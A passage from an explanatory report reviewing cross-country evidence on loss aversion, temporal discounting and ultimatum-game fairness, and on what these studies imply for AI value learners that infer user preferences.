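| Nicaragua | 2.88 | 2.38 | €21.80 |

Germany has the lowest λ of the 30 countries in both models. Nicaragua has the highest in the first model and Nigeria in the second. In the first model, 13 countries differ significantly from the United States, and all 13 have a higher λ. Each country's estimate is rough because it comes from about 100 students, but the gap of 1.27 between Nicaragua and the United States, with a standard error of 0.28, is far too large to be noise.

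Among students, country accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in λ. In the Global Preference Survey, country accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in willingness to take risks, or perhaps 18 per cent after allowing for noise. If the student figure holds more widely, a user's country predicts her λ better than it predicts her general willingness to take risks, though most of the variation is still between people in the same country.

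#### Why poorer countries look both bolder and more loss averse

Students in poorer countries were, on average, more willing to take risks when a gamble had only gains or only losses, but they were also more loss averse, with higher λs. The researchers estimate that a country with a tenth of American income per head would have a λ about 0.45 higher than the American one. The link between income and λ remained when they controlled for geography, legal history and the quality of institutions. But the United Kingdom and Germany are both rich, and their λs are almost as far apart as those of Nicaragua and Germany.

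The same people can be both bolder and more afraid of losses partly because of how λ is estimated. It is inferred as the value that reconciles a student's caution about the mixed gamble with her choices in the other 27. In Nicaragua, the estimates imply a weight of 0.57 for an even chance of winning and 0.44 for an even chance of losing. With such optimistic weights, a student should readily accept mixed gambles, so if she still requires a possible gain of €21.80 to risk losing €10, λ has to be 2.88 to fit her choices. In Germany the weights are 0.45 and 0.50, so a smaller λ is enough to fit the students' caution. The λ in Nicaragua is almost twice the German one, but the gain that students there require is only about a third larger.

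A value learner that used these λs without the weights would exaggerate how much German and Nicaraguan students differ. Suppose one student from each country refuses the bet from the first section, an even chance of winning the voucher or losing $20. With λ alone, the learner would conclude that the voucher is worth less than $29 to the German and less than $58 to the Nicaraguan. With the weights included, the limits are $33 and $44.

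Patterns within countries are no easier to apply to other groups. Students with better grades had slightly lower λs in this experiment, whereas in the American public, people who did well on reasoning tests were more loss averse than people who did badly. These results need not contradict each other, because grades and reasoning scores differ and the students cover a narrow range of ability. But a designer who used either result to adjust λ for education in the other group would adjust it in the wrong direction.

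### The 53-country survey

Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens surveyed more countries. Their first report, *Prospect Theory around the World* (2011), described substantial differences in loss aversion across 45 countries. The survey later grew to 53 countries, and *Risk Preferences Around the World* (2015) reported that people in every one were, on average, risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses.

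Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, explain the differences in loss aversion between countries mainly by culture, which they measured with Geert Hofstede's scales. They found more loss aversion where people scored higher on three of these scales: individualism; power distance, which is roughly how far people accept that those lower down should defer to those above them; and masculinity, which includes the belief that careers matter more for men than for women. Rich countries tend to be individualistic and poor ones tend to have high power distance, so these results don't give a simple rule about income.

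In their own data, l'Haridon and Vieider found almost no role for Hofstede's scales. This is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues than it seems, because the analysis in the supplement compares students only with others in the same country. It can test whether more individualistic Germans are more loss averse than other Germans, but not whether more individualistic countries are more loss averse than other countries. Students who scored higher on masculinity did have somewhat higher λs, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

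The two teams disagree more seriously about method. The 53-country survey asked economics students how much they would pay for hypothetical gambles. l'Haridon and Vieider object that paying for a gamble turns it into a mixed one, because the buyer can end up with less than she started with. Suppose a student with a λ of 2, but otherwise risk-neutral, is offered an even chance of €20 or nothing. She will value the gamble at €10 if she is choosing between it and a certain sum, but she will pay only €6.67 to buy it, because at that price the possible loss of €6.67 offsets the possible gain of €13.33. A researcher would then mistake her loss aversion for risk aversion about gains.

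They also point out that the survey had too few questions to estimate every part of prospect theory. In a later analysis, Rieger and colleagues therefore had to assume that people weigh chances of winning and chances of losing in the same way. This assumption can change the estimates considerably. If the weights in the formula had to be equal, the same mixed choices would give a λ of 2.18 instead of 2.88 for Nicaragua, and 1.65 instead of 1.47 for Germany.

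Both projects found real differences between countries, so neither gives much support for using one λ for everyone. They help much less with choosing a λ for a particular country, because the estimate depends on the questions and the model used.

### Trading among the Hadza

All of these participants live with money and prices. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who mostly do not. The Hadza live by hunting and gathering, own little more than they can carry and share almost all their food. Some of them live near the village of Mangola, where tourists come to watch them hunt and buy their bows and arrows. One car of tourists a week visited the area in the 1995 high season, and by 2010 there were 10 to 20. The other camps are hard to reach, and tourists seldom visit them.

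The researchers gave 91 adults from eight camps one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. They then did the same with two lighters. Because the starting items were random, about half of the participants should have received the item they liked less and swapped it. People in the remote camps swapped 53 per cent of the time. Those near Mangola swapped only 25 per cent of the time, a clear endowment effect. In a classic experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, only about 10 per cent swapped.

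Apicella and colleagues tested several other explanations. Only 3.8 per cent of the social ties they examined linked the camps near Mangola with those on the far side of the lake, whereas there should have been many such friendships if people attached to their belongings had moved towards the village. Swapping was near 25 per cent in the tourist area and near 50 per cent elsewhere, however remote the camp, whereas it should have changed steadily with distance from the village if familiarity with biscuits and lighters mattered. The result also held when participants did not touch the item before deciding. With only eight camps, some unnoticed local difference could still have played a part.

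The researchers can't say which part of contact with outsiders produced the effect. It could be buying and selling, new goods, or watching how visitors behave. They mention a theory that people refuse to trade when they suspect a bad price, which requires some idea of a normal price. If that is right, the difference between the camps has little to do with how much people dislike losses.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about λ, and nobody offered the Hadza a mixed gamble. It is more useful as a warning about inferring preferences from inaction. In the remote camps, someone who keeps her biscuits probably prefers them. Suppose that half of the people near Mangola would prefer the other packet and that everyone who swaps is among them. Then 25 of every 75 people who keep their packet would prefer the other one. An assistant that took keeping a packet as a sign of liking it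 would be wrong about a third of the people who keep theirs, though they share an ethnic group and a language with those it gets right.

### Choices from experience and from descriptions

In a more recent experiment, the format of the choice made a difference. Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, tested 561 people in countries including the United States, Japan, Morocco and India. Participants first learned by trial and error what abstract symbols paid. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75 per cent chance of paying 10 points and the worse symbol had a 25 per cent chance. Another pair had the same chances of paying 1 point.

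The researchers then mixed the pairs. The worse of the 10-point symbols was worth 2.5 points on average and the better of the 1-point symbols 0.75, but when participants chose between these two, they picked the more valuable one just 33 per cent of the time. They had learned to see it as the worse symbol in its pair. This happened in all 11 countries, with no significant differences between them.

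Participants also chose between lotteries with the chances and prizes written out. In this task, 60 per cent picked the more valuable option in the same comparison, and choices differed between countries. In the researchers' model, 10 points were worth about 6.2 to a typical Israeli participant and about 2.8 to a typical Chilean, which makes the Chilean much more reluctant to take a risk for a large prize.

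No one could lose points in either task, so the experiment does not measure λ. It is still relevant to Walasek and Stewart's idea that λ depends on the range of bets on a list, because they too assume that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen. If people do this everywhere, the habit could be a better candidate for a shared assumption than any value of λ. However, the shared effect appeared in choices learned from experience, while studies of λ nearly always use written gambles, the format in which the countries differed. With about 50 participants per country, the experiment could also have missed modest differences in the first task.

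### What student samples can hide

Apart from the Hadza, most of the people in these studies had attended university. l'Haridon and Vieider tested only students, and Rieger and colleagues tested economics students. In ten of the 11 countries that Anllo and colleagues visited, every participant had been to university. Ruggeri's team recruited through social media, personal contacts and a paid online platform. Their participants had a median age of 29, and 67 per cent had a university education. Fourteen of the team's 19 countries are in Europe, and none is in Africa or South Asia.

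Using students keeps the samples similar in age and schooling. L'Haridon and Vieider also checked whether students' results hold for other people. In Ethiopia, the poorest country in their experiment, a related project gave similar tasks to a representative sample of the rural population. The villagers' attitudes to risk were much like those of students in Addis Ababa, and both groups were more risk tolerant than Western students. Studies in Denmark and Switzerland also found at most minor differences between students and other adults.

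These checks concern attitudes to risk in general. Chapman and colleagues found that around half of American adults were loss tolerant, while most of the students they tested were loss averse, so a student sample that reflects a population's risk tolerance can still misrepresent its λ. If students are unusually loss averse in every country, λ could be above 1 in all 30 student samples and still be below 1 for much of the world's population.

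The gap between students and the public may also differ from country to country, which would make even comparisons between countries unreliable. In the 30-country experiment, American students had a λ of about 1.6 and Ethiopian students one of about 2.5, a difference of 0.9. Suppose the typical American adult has a λ of 1, which is 0.6 lower than the students'. If rural Ethiopians have the same λ as Ethiopian students, the real difference between the two populations is 1.5. If their λ is also 0.6 lower than the students', the difference is still 0.9, but a typical λ in Ethiopia is 1.9. Offering rural Ethiopians some bets that lose money on average, as Chapman and colleagues did in the United States, would show which case is closer to the truth.

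## Temporal discounting across countries

The international evidence on discounting is better than the evidence on loss aversion because it includes the representative samples of the Global Preference Survey as well as students and online volunteers. But it is harder to interpret, because someone who takes money now instead of more later may be impatient, but may also need the money, expect prices to rise or doubt that the later payment will arrive.

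### Three discount curves

Researchers mostly use one of three formulas for what a reward of x, due in t years, is worth to a person today:

- Exponential: δ^t × x
- Hyperbolic: x / (1 + kt)
- Quasi-hyperbolic: x if the reward is immediate, and β × δ^t × x if it comes later

In the exponential formula, every year of waiting removes the same share of the value. In the hyperbolic formula, which Evans and colleagues built into their learner, the first year removes the most and each further year removes a smaller share. The quasi-hyperbolic formula makes a single cut, β, to everything that is not immediate and then discounts at a steady rate. A β below 1 is present bias, and a β of 1 turns the formula back into the exponential one. (This β has nothing to do with the power β in prospect theory.)

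Suppose a woman can have $500 on one date or $600 one year later. The table shows what each payment is worth to her today under each formula, with δ = 0.8 in the exponential formula, k = 0.25 in the hyperbolic one, and β = 0.85 and δ = 0.95 in the quasi-hyperbolic one.

| Her choice | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 now or $600 in 1 year | $500 or $480 | $500 or $480 | $500 or $485 |
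| $500 in 1 year or $600 in 2 years | $400 or $384 | $400 or $400 | $404 or $460 |
| $500 in 5 years or $600 in 6 years | $164 or $157 | $222 or $240 | $329 or $375 |

Under all three formulas, she takes the $500 if she can have it now. If the dates are moved five years later, she still chooses the $500 only under the exponential formula. As the dates approach, she switches to the $500 when it is a year away under the hyperbolic formula, but only when it is available immediately under the quasi-hyperbolic one. An assistant using an exponential model would have to treat one of her two answers as a mistake. With either of the other models, it could explain both answers but would still have to decide which one to act on.

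### Choices in 61 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries to a survey given in 40 languages. All the choices were hypothetical. One set used sums of about a tenth of a month's household income in local currency, so people in the United States chose between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. Anyone who took the $500 then saw a later sum of $600 and, if they still chose the $500, $750. Anyone who chose to wait saw $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the questions with bills to pay instead of money to receive, and again with gains ten times as large.

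Each participant received a score from 0 to 19 based on all their answers. A person who always waits for gains and pays bills early scores 0, and one who always takes gains at once and puts off bills scores 19. The average was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina.

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that discounting exists in every country. That is a modest claim, because a person scores 0 only if she would wait a year for an extra 1 per cent. Anyone who could earn more than that in a bank has a reason to take the $500 now, however patient she is. The spread of scores is more useful to a designer. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 20 per cent of the variation. If scores follow a bell curve in each country, a random person from Argentina would still score higher than a random person from Japan about 92 per cent of the time, but those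 are the two most extreme countries in the study.

The survey also tested for five anomalies, which are patterns of choice that steady discounting can't produce:

- Gain–loss asymmetry: a person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year.
- Delay–speedup asymmetry: she takes $500 now when waiting would add $50, but waits for $550 when getting the money early would cost her $50.
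- Present bias: she takes $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but prefers $550 in 24 months to $500 in 12.
- Absolute magnitude: she takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now.
- Subadditivity: she discounts more over two separate periods of 12 months than over a single period of 24.

Fifty-four per cent of participants showed at least one anomaly. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, appearing in 40.1 per cent of participants and ranking first in 49 of the 61 countries. Present bias and delay–speedup asymmetry came next, followed by absolute magnitude at 13.8 per cent and subadditivity, which had stricter criteria, at 10.7 per cent. Every anomaly appeared in every country, and country explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in who showed the four main ones.

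The anomalies vary less between countries than the overall level of discounting does. But most people did not show present bias on this test, and a learner that assumed it for everyone would contradict the data in every region. The test is also coarse because it relies on a few yes-or-no answers. It can't detect present bias in people who take the sooner sum every time, because they never reverse their choice. This probably explains the odd result that people in countries with higher inflation showed fewer anomalies of most kinds, since they kept taking the sooner sum.

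People discounted slightly more in poorer countries and in more unequal ones. A person's income relative to the local median made no detectable difference. People with more financial assets discounted less, except for the very richest. People with more debt also discounted less, which is surprising if debt is a sign of impatience. One possible reason is that banks lend mostly to people with secure incomes. Inflation had a modest effect at ordinary levels and a strong one when it was extreme.

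The sample leans towards younger, better-educated and somewhat richer people, because the team recruited largely through online discussions and local organisations. The team also discarded nearly half of the 25,877 responses, often because people failed an attention check or left the survey unfinished. People without internet access, who include many of the world's poorest, are largely missing.

### Other surveys of patience

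Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016) found in *How time preferences differ* that people in all 53 countries studied discounted the near future more steeply than the far future, as the hyperbolic formula predicts. People also differed more in how they discounted short delays than long ones. Hofstede's cultural scales explained part of the variation between countries, even after the researchers allowed for income, inflation and growth. People were more willing to wait in individualistic countries and in those with a long-term orientation. Discounting was more strongly hyperbolic where people scored high on uncertainty avoidance (roughly, discomfort with the unknown).

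An earlier report from the same project, covering 45 countries, found little or no correlation between discounting and income, inflation or interest rates, according to *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*. This seems to conflict with the 61-country study, perhaps because the participants outside the West were students of economics or business. Students in poor countries are less likely than their neighbours to be short of money, so a survey of students could easily miss the effect of hardship.

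The Global Preference Survey avoids that problem by sampling whole populations. Falk and colleagues report that the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, with the Scandinavians especially patient. Western Europe scores 0.49 standard deviations above the world average and sub-Saharan Africa 0.16 below it. Average patience differs significantly in 83 per cent of pairs of the 76 countries. Still, most of the variation is between people in the same country, as in the 61-country study.

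These rankings are fairly robust. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021), in *Universal time preference*, combined several data sets into one score per country. The score correlates with patience at 0.89 in the Global Preference Survey and 0.82 in the 53-country survey, though some of this agreement is automatic because the score draws on both surveys. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, also find broadly similar patterns across the available data sets, but with systematic differences between measurement methods. A designer can therefore be more confident that Swedes are patient by world standards than that any particular value of δ describes them.

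#### Small-scale societies

There is much less evidence from foragers, herders and small-scale farmers. The best-known figure is the tenfold difference in discounting between the Tsimane of Bolivia and WEIRD participants. If k were 0.25 for an American and 2.5 for a Tsimane farmer, a promise of $600 in a year would be worth $480 now to the American and $171 to the farmer. But a farmer with nowhere safe to keep money, and no way to find a visiting researcher a year later, has good reasons to take whatever is offered immediately.

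Even the choice of sums can distort such comparisons. *Cultural Differences* treated 2,000 Kenyan shillings as equivalent to $100 for the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya, because the two sums buy about the same amount. But 2,000 shillings may be worth far more to someone who seldom handles cash than $100 is to an American. Some people are more patient when the sums are larger, so matching sums by purchasing power could make a poor population look more patient than it is.

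### Present bias for money, effort and food

Present bias has to be measured separately, because a person can discount heavily without it. The 53-country result suggests that present bias is widespread. Many experiments now measure it with the convex time budget, in which participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for later earns interest. Researchers can estimate β, δ and the curvature of the value function together by varying the dates and the interest rate.

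Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. About 77 per cent were below 1. The average was much closer to 1 for money than for effort. In the effort experiments, participants divide tedious tasks between dates, and present-biased participants give themselves less work today than they would have chosen for the same day in advance.

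*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and found stronger present bias for both money and other rewards.

| Meta-analysis | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort only) |
| Imai and colleagues, corrected for selective reporting | Close to 1 | 0.90 to 0.93 (effort only) |
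| Cheung and colleagues, corrected for selective reporting | 0.94 | 0.75 (effort, consumption and others) |

With a β of 0.94, any delay reduces the value of a payment by 6 per cent before any steady discounting, while with a β of 0.75 a delayed reward loses a quarter of its value. The corrected figures for effort are uncertain, because another correction method that Imai and colleagues tried put β at 0.99. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards, and found weaker present bias for effort than for rewards such as real consumption.

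The difference between money and other rewards makes sense. Someone who receives $20 today may not spend it until next week, so her choice of payment date is weak evidence of when she wants to enjoy something. But she experiences a meal or an hour of dull work when it happens.

The low estimates for money may also be partly due to how researchers pay people. They often delay the earlier payment a little so that both payments are equally easy to collect. *How Soon is Now?*, which describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, points out that this delay could remove the immediacy that present bias depends on. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias in experiments that paid people by the end of the session than in those that promised the money by the end of the day. A quasi-hyperbolic learner therefore needs a definition of "now", which for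 money may be a matter of hours.

Present bias may also depend on who takes part. In an earlier experiment, Cheung, Tymula and Wang asked 697 low-income Chinese high school students to divide money and food between two dates, once in advance and once on the earlier date itself. The students allocated 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food to the earlier date when they decided on the day than when they decided in advance. Present bias was at least as strong for money as for food, unlike in the meta-analyses. The researchers suggest that participants in other studies may have been too well off to have serious problems with self-control. The students' choices about money also predicted their drinking, smoking and school results better than their choices about food did.

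### Need, inflation and distrust

All these estimates assume that a choice about dates reflects an attitude to time. To see what else it could reflect, let D be the value today of $1 that someone has promised to pay in t years:

D = β × δ^t × p × m / (1 + π)^t

Here p is the chance that the payment arrives, π is the yearly rate of inflation, and m is how useful a dollar will be to the person then relative to how useful it is now, at constant prices. If she is short of money today and expects to be comfortable next year, m is below 1. Combining the explanations this way is a simplification, but it shows how easily a learner can confuse them.

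A woman who prefers $500 now to $600 in a year may be applying a discount factor, D, of 0.8, which makes the $600 worth $480 to her. That could be because she is impatient, with a δ of 0.8. She could also be perfectly patient but expect 25 per cent inflation, see a one-in-five chance of not being paid, or value a dollar a fifth less next year because her rent is due this week. A learner given only this choice can't distinguish these cases.

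Distrust can produce the same choices as present bias. Suppose she thinks any promise of money has a 15 per cent chance of failing, whether it falls due next week or in six years. Then p is 0.85 for every future payment and 1 for cash in hand, which has the same effect as a β of 0.85. With a δ of 0.95, she would reverse her choice as in the table, although she has no problem with self-control.

#### Inflation

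The strong effect of extreme inflation in the 61-country study shows that people respond to it, or to something that comes with it. However, in countries with severe hyperinflation, people discounted gains very heavily but did not do the same with bills. This is hard to explain by expected inflation or impatience alone, since either should make people want to pay a fixed bill as late as possible. People may have disliked owing money in an unstable economy, or they may have treated the two kinds of question differently, but the survey can't show which.

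Researchers can also try to remove inflation from the choice. Falk and colleagues told people to assume that prices would not change, and the country averages still differed widely. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) also paid real money. Their 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States chose between a sum today and larger sums in 12 months. The later payments rose with inflation, and the local laboratory guaranteed them.

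In all five countries, students who had seemed patient in the Global Preference Survey's hypothetical choices also tended to wait for real money. That correlation would be hard to explain if the hypothetical answers reflected only inflation or doubts about payment. But a student who distrusts every institution could still look impatient on both tests. The correlations are also between students in the same country, so they don't show that preferences explain why Swedes and Kenyans choose differently.

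#### Distrust

If patience scores mostly measured trust, countries with higher average trust should also be more patient. In the Global Preference Survey, the correlation between the two country averages is only 0.19, which is not statistically significant. However, the trust question asks whether other people have the best intentions, and someone can believe that while distrusting banks.

Experimenters have tried to reduce distrust, for example by handing out the researcher's business card so that participants can complain if the money doesn't come. Of the 67 convex time budget studies that Imai and colleagues identified, 46 took such a step. If distrust caused present bias, these steps should move β closer to 1. In the money experiments, they were associated with a slightly lower β, though this depended on what else the analysis included. Imai and colleagues regard distrust as a minor factor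 in experiments that control for it.

The effort experiments are stronger evidence that at least some people have a real present bias, because a person who puts off a boring task is not worried that the task will fail to arrive. If present bias for money came only from distrust of the payer, it should vanish for effort, but the meta-analyses find that it is larger for effort. The experiments do not show how much of an ordinary person's preference for immediate cash comes from distrust, because a university laboratory is a more reliable payer than many employers, insurers or governments.

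#### Need

The evidence on need is more mixed. In the 61-country study, people with more assets were more patient, which is consistent with need making people choose money now. But patient people also save more, so patience could be the cause of their greater assets. Having a low income compared with one's compatriots, which should indicate need, made no detectable difference.

Spending records may reveal more than survey answers, but what they suggest about patience can depend on which days they cover. Ruggeri and colleagues show how 15,568 Americans spent money around the time they received pandemic relief payments in 2020. Right after the payment, people who earned less than about $28,000 a year spent more than 23 times their usual amount, and people who earned more spent about 10 times theirs. Within days, the groups' spending relative to their usual amounts was almost identical. Data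 from the first few days would lead an assistant to rate poorer people as far less patient, while data from the following weeks would show no difference. A backlog of bills would explain this pattern better than a lasting difference in patience, though the records don't show what people bought.

A good test of whether need makes people choose immediate money would compare their choices about money and effort just before and just after payday. Someone who is short of cash should prefer immediate money more strongly before payday, but her willingness to postpone a dull task should stay about the same. If she is generally more impulsive before payday, both kinds of choice should change.

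#### Circumstances that become preferences

People's time preferences can change with their circumstances. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements from 2,266 people during 2020. Their patience changed from day to day and was correlated with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospitalisations. A discount rate measured during one bad week could therefore mislead an assistant about the same user a month later.

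Other changes last for decades. Bertermann (2026), in *The Adolescent Origins of Patience*, used the Global Preference Survey to compare people of different ages in the same country. Those who had lived through natural disasters, inflation crises or government defaults between the ages of 13 and 17 were less patient as adults. The same events at other ages had no detectable effect. Children of immigrants to Germany showed a similar pattern for crises in their parents' country of origin. They had not lived through those crises themselves, so Bertermann concludes that the effect is psychological rather than material. If that is right, some steep discounting begins as a response to instability and persists after the instability has ended.

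### What a learner can carry to a new setting

Only δ and β in the formula might stay the same when a person moves between settings. The other quantities depend on the place, the payer or the moment, so a learner should estimate them again in each new setting. Suppose prices in a user's country rise by 60 per cent a year, and she is indifferent between 500 now and 1,000 in a year in local money. A learner that ignored inflation would estimate D as 0.5. If she then moved to a country with stable prices, the learner would choose $500 today for her over $900 in a year.

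At today's prices, the 1,000 is worth 625. After adjusting for this, the learner is left with a discount factor of 500/625, or 0.8, so in the new country it should wait for anything above $625. It still can't attribute the 0.8 to impatience. If all of it came from a one-in-five chance that her old employer wouldn't pay, she would wait for anything above $500 from a payer she trusted completely. If it came from an unstable adolescence, she would probably still have a discount factor of 0.8 after moving.

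The learner can find out more by changing one condition at a time, asking whether she would wait if a bank she trusts guaranteed the money, if the later sum rose with prices, or if she had an extra month's pay in her account. It also needs to account for the type of reward when estimating β. An estimate from bank transfers, where β is close to 1, would overstate her self-control when she orders lunch, and one from snacks would understate it when she plans her savings.

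## Fairness in ultimatum games across societies

Choices in an ultimatum game are harder to interpret than choices about bets or payment dates, because they reflect both what a player wants and what she expects the other player to do. But researchers have run the game with foragers, herders and whale hunters as well as students, so the results cover many more ways of life than the evidence on loss aversion does.

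### The prediction and the first experiment

Güth and Kocher point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that the tiny offer predicted by self-interest is only one of many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only her own. If the responder has decided to refuse anything below 50 out of 100, the proposer does best to offer exactly 50, and the responder never has to carry out her threat. The same reasoning works for any other split. To predict a tiny offer, one must also assume that nobody believes a threat that would cost the responder money to carry out.

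Güth ran the first ultimatum game experiment with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. The 21 proposers had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. They offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of them offered half. One responder gave up 1.20 marks because the proposer wanted to keep 2.80. A week later, with experienced players, the mean offer was 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half, as Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides. Offers fell, as the theory would suggest, but responders still rejected five of the 21.

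Later experiments with students mostly produced mean offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Güth and Kocher stress that a rejection leaves both players poorer, so a responder who rejects an offer cannot be trying to maximise the total. *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a modelling paper, draws on several meta-analyses and reports that experiments across societies consistently find neither the tiny-offer equilibrium nor strategies that fit any other equilibrium.

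### Four cities and a village in the Amazon

In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues published the first well-known comparison of ultimatum games between countries, with players in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003) reports that players in all four cities behaved alike in another game that resembled a market, so Roth's team concluded that languages, currencies and experimenters could not explain the different ultimatum results.

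In the first round, proposers offered 45 per cent on average in Pittsburgh and 36 per cent in Jerusalem. Israeli responders also rejected more offers, a third of the total compared with 22 per cent in Pittsburgh. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted one model to the data and found that responders in all four countries, on average, gave the proposer's earnings a negative weight. This result covers only people in cities.

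The first big surprise came from the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families supply nearly all their own needs by farming, hunting and fishing. Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, had 21 pairs divide 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the companies that occasionally hire there. The mean offer was 26 per cent and the most common was 15 per cent. Responders rejected only one of the ten offers below 20 per cent.

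Henrich then used the same script with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles and raised the stake to $160, which was also about 2.3 days' pay for them. They offered 48 per cent on average. In interviews, students said they would reject unfair offers, by which they usually meant offers below 25 per cent. Several Machiguenga said they would accept any amount of money, and they seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck. The few Machiguenga who offered half all had more contact with Westerners, especially missionaries.

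Henrich concluded that people bring different, socially transmitted rules to the same game. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* re-examines his study and questions whether the game can serve as a "social thermometer" whose readings researchers can compare across cultures. The interviews lend this doubt some support. If the Machiguenga treated the game as a lottery in which the other player had been luckier, their acceptance of 15 per cent is weak evidence of how they would treat a neighbour who took more than his share of a catch.

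### Fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in twelve countries to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 564 pairs, who played anonymously for at least a day's wages. The table shows ten of the societies.

| Society | Main livelihood | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
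|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Researcher staged the offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | Gardening | 43% | 2 of 15 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
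| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

In every society, at least half of proposers offered more than the smallest possible amount. But in about half of the societies, responders accepted nearly every offer, as self-interest predicts, though in some of these they rarely received a low offer. Among the Tsimane, 47 per cent of offers were 30 per cent of the stake or less, and responders rejected none of these. A learner that expected responders everywhere to punish low offers would be wrong about the Tsimane.

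A high offer can come from generosity or from fear of rejection. For societies with enough rejections, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most. The mean offer was higher than this estimate in every case, although in about half of these societies the gap could be due to chance. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the larger gaps, since the Shona of Zimbabwe, for example, would have to value a 50% chance of $9 at about 4 cents. But proposers did not know how often responders would reject offers, and very pessimistic guesses would justify most of the offers.

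Players in the dictator game have no reason to fear rejection, because the other player cannot refuse. The Orma gave away 31 per cent in this game, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent. These amounts were 70, 60 and 86 per cent of their respective ultimatum game offers, so fear of rejection probably explains less than half of a typical offer among these three peoples.

#### Markets and shared work

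Two features of a society went together with its mean offer. One was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with others outside the close family. The other was market integration, which combined how often people buy and sell with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their politics. With each society scored by rank, the best-fitting line was

mean offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

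Lamalera, where large crews hunt whales together, scores 7 and 9, which gives a predicted offer of 52 per cent. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, which gives a predicted offer of 34 per cent. The actual offers were 57 and 26 per cent, so the predictions rank the two societies correctly but understate the gap between them. Together, the two scores account for 47 per cent of the variation between societies in mean offers.

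The scores are rough. The field researchers produced several of them after running the games, by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. The data also can't show whether markets make people fairer or fair-minded people trade more. The pattern mostly disappears within societies. People who worked for wages offered more among the Orma, but not in six other groups. A designer could use the formula to guess the average offer in an untested society, but not to guess that a user who works for wages is more generous than someone in the same society who doesn't.

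The project's later rounds improved on some of this. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) covered 15 populations and added a game in which a third player could pay to fine a proposer who had shared too little with someone else. In every population, some people paid to punish, and punishment increased as the split became more unequal. The amount of punishment varied widely between populations, and those that punished more also tended to give more away.

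*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) measured involvement in markets by the share of their calories that people buy, instead of using the researchers' own rankings. People in populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. Followers of Christianity or Islam also made fairer offers in some of the games, and larger communities punished more. The link between markets and fairer offers therefore does not depend on those rankings, though it is still a correlation.

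#### Games and daily life

In several places, behaviour in the games resembled daily life. On Lamalera, a designated person divides each whale into fixed shares for crew, sailmaker and others, and 63 per cent of proposers split the stake equally. Aché hunters share meat widely and often leave their catch outside the camp to avoid boasting. In the game, the Aché made high offers and rejected none. Hadza hunters also share, but reluctantly, and sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. The Hadza made low offers and rejected many of them.

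These parallels are suggestive, but the researchers drew most of them after seeing the results. The experimenter working with the Aché had even explained the game by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* states that earlier studies in small-scale societies found little correspondence between anonymous games and real-life cooperation. In its own game, hunter-gatherers knew who would receive what, and their choices matched their everyday cooperation. To predict how someone shares with her neighbours, a value-learning system would do better to observe her sharing with people she knows than playing an anonymous game.

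### Averages over regions

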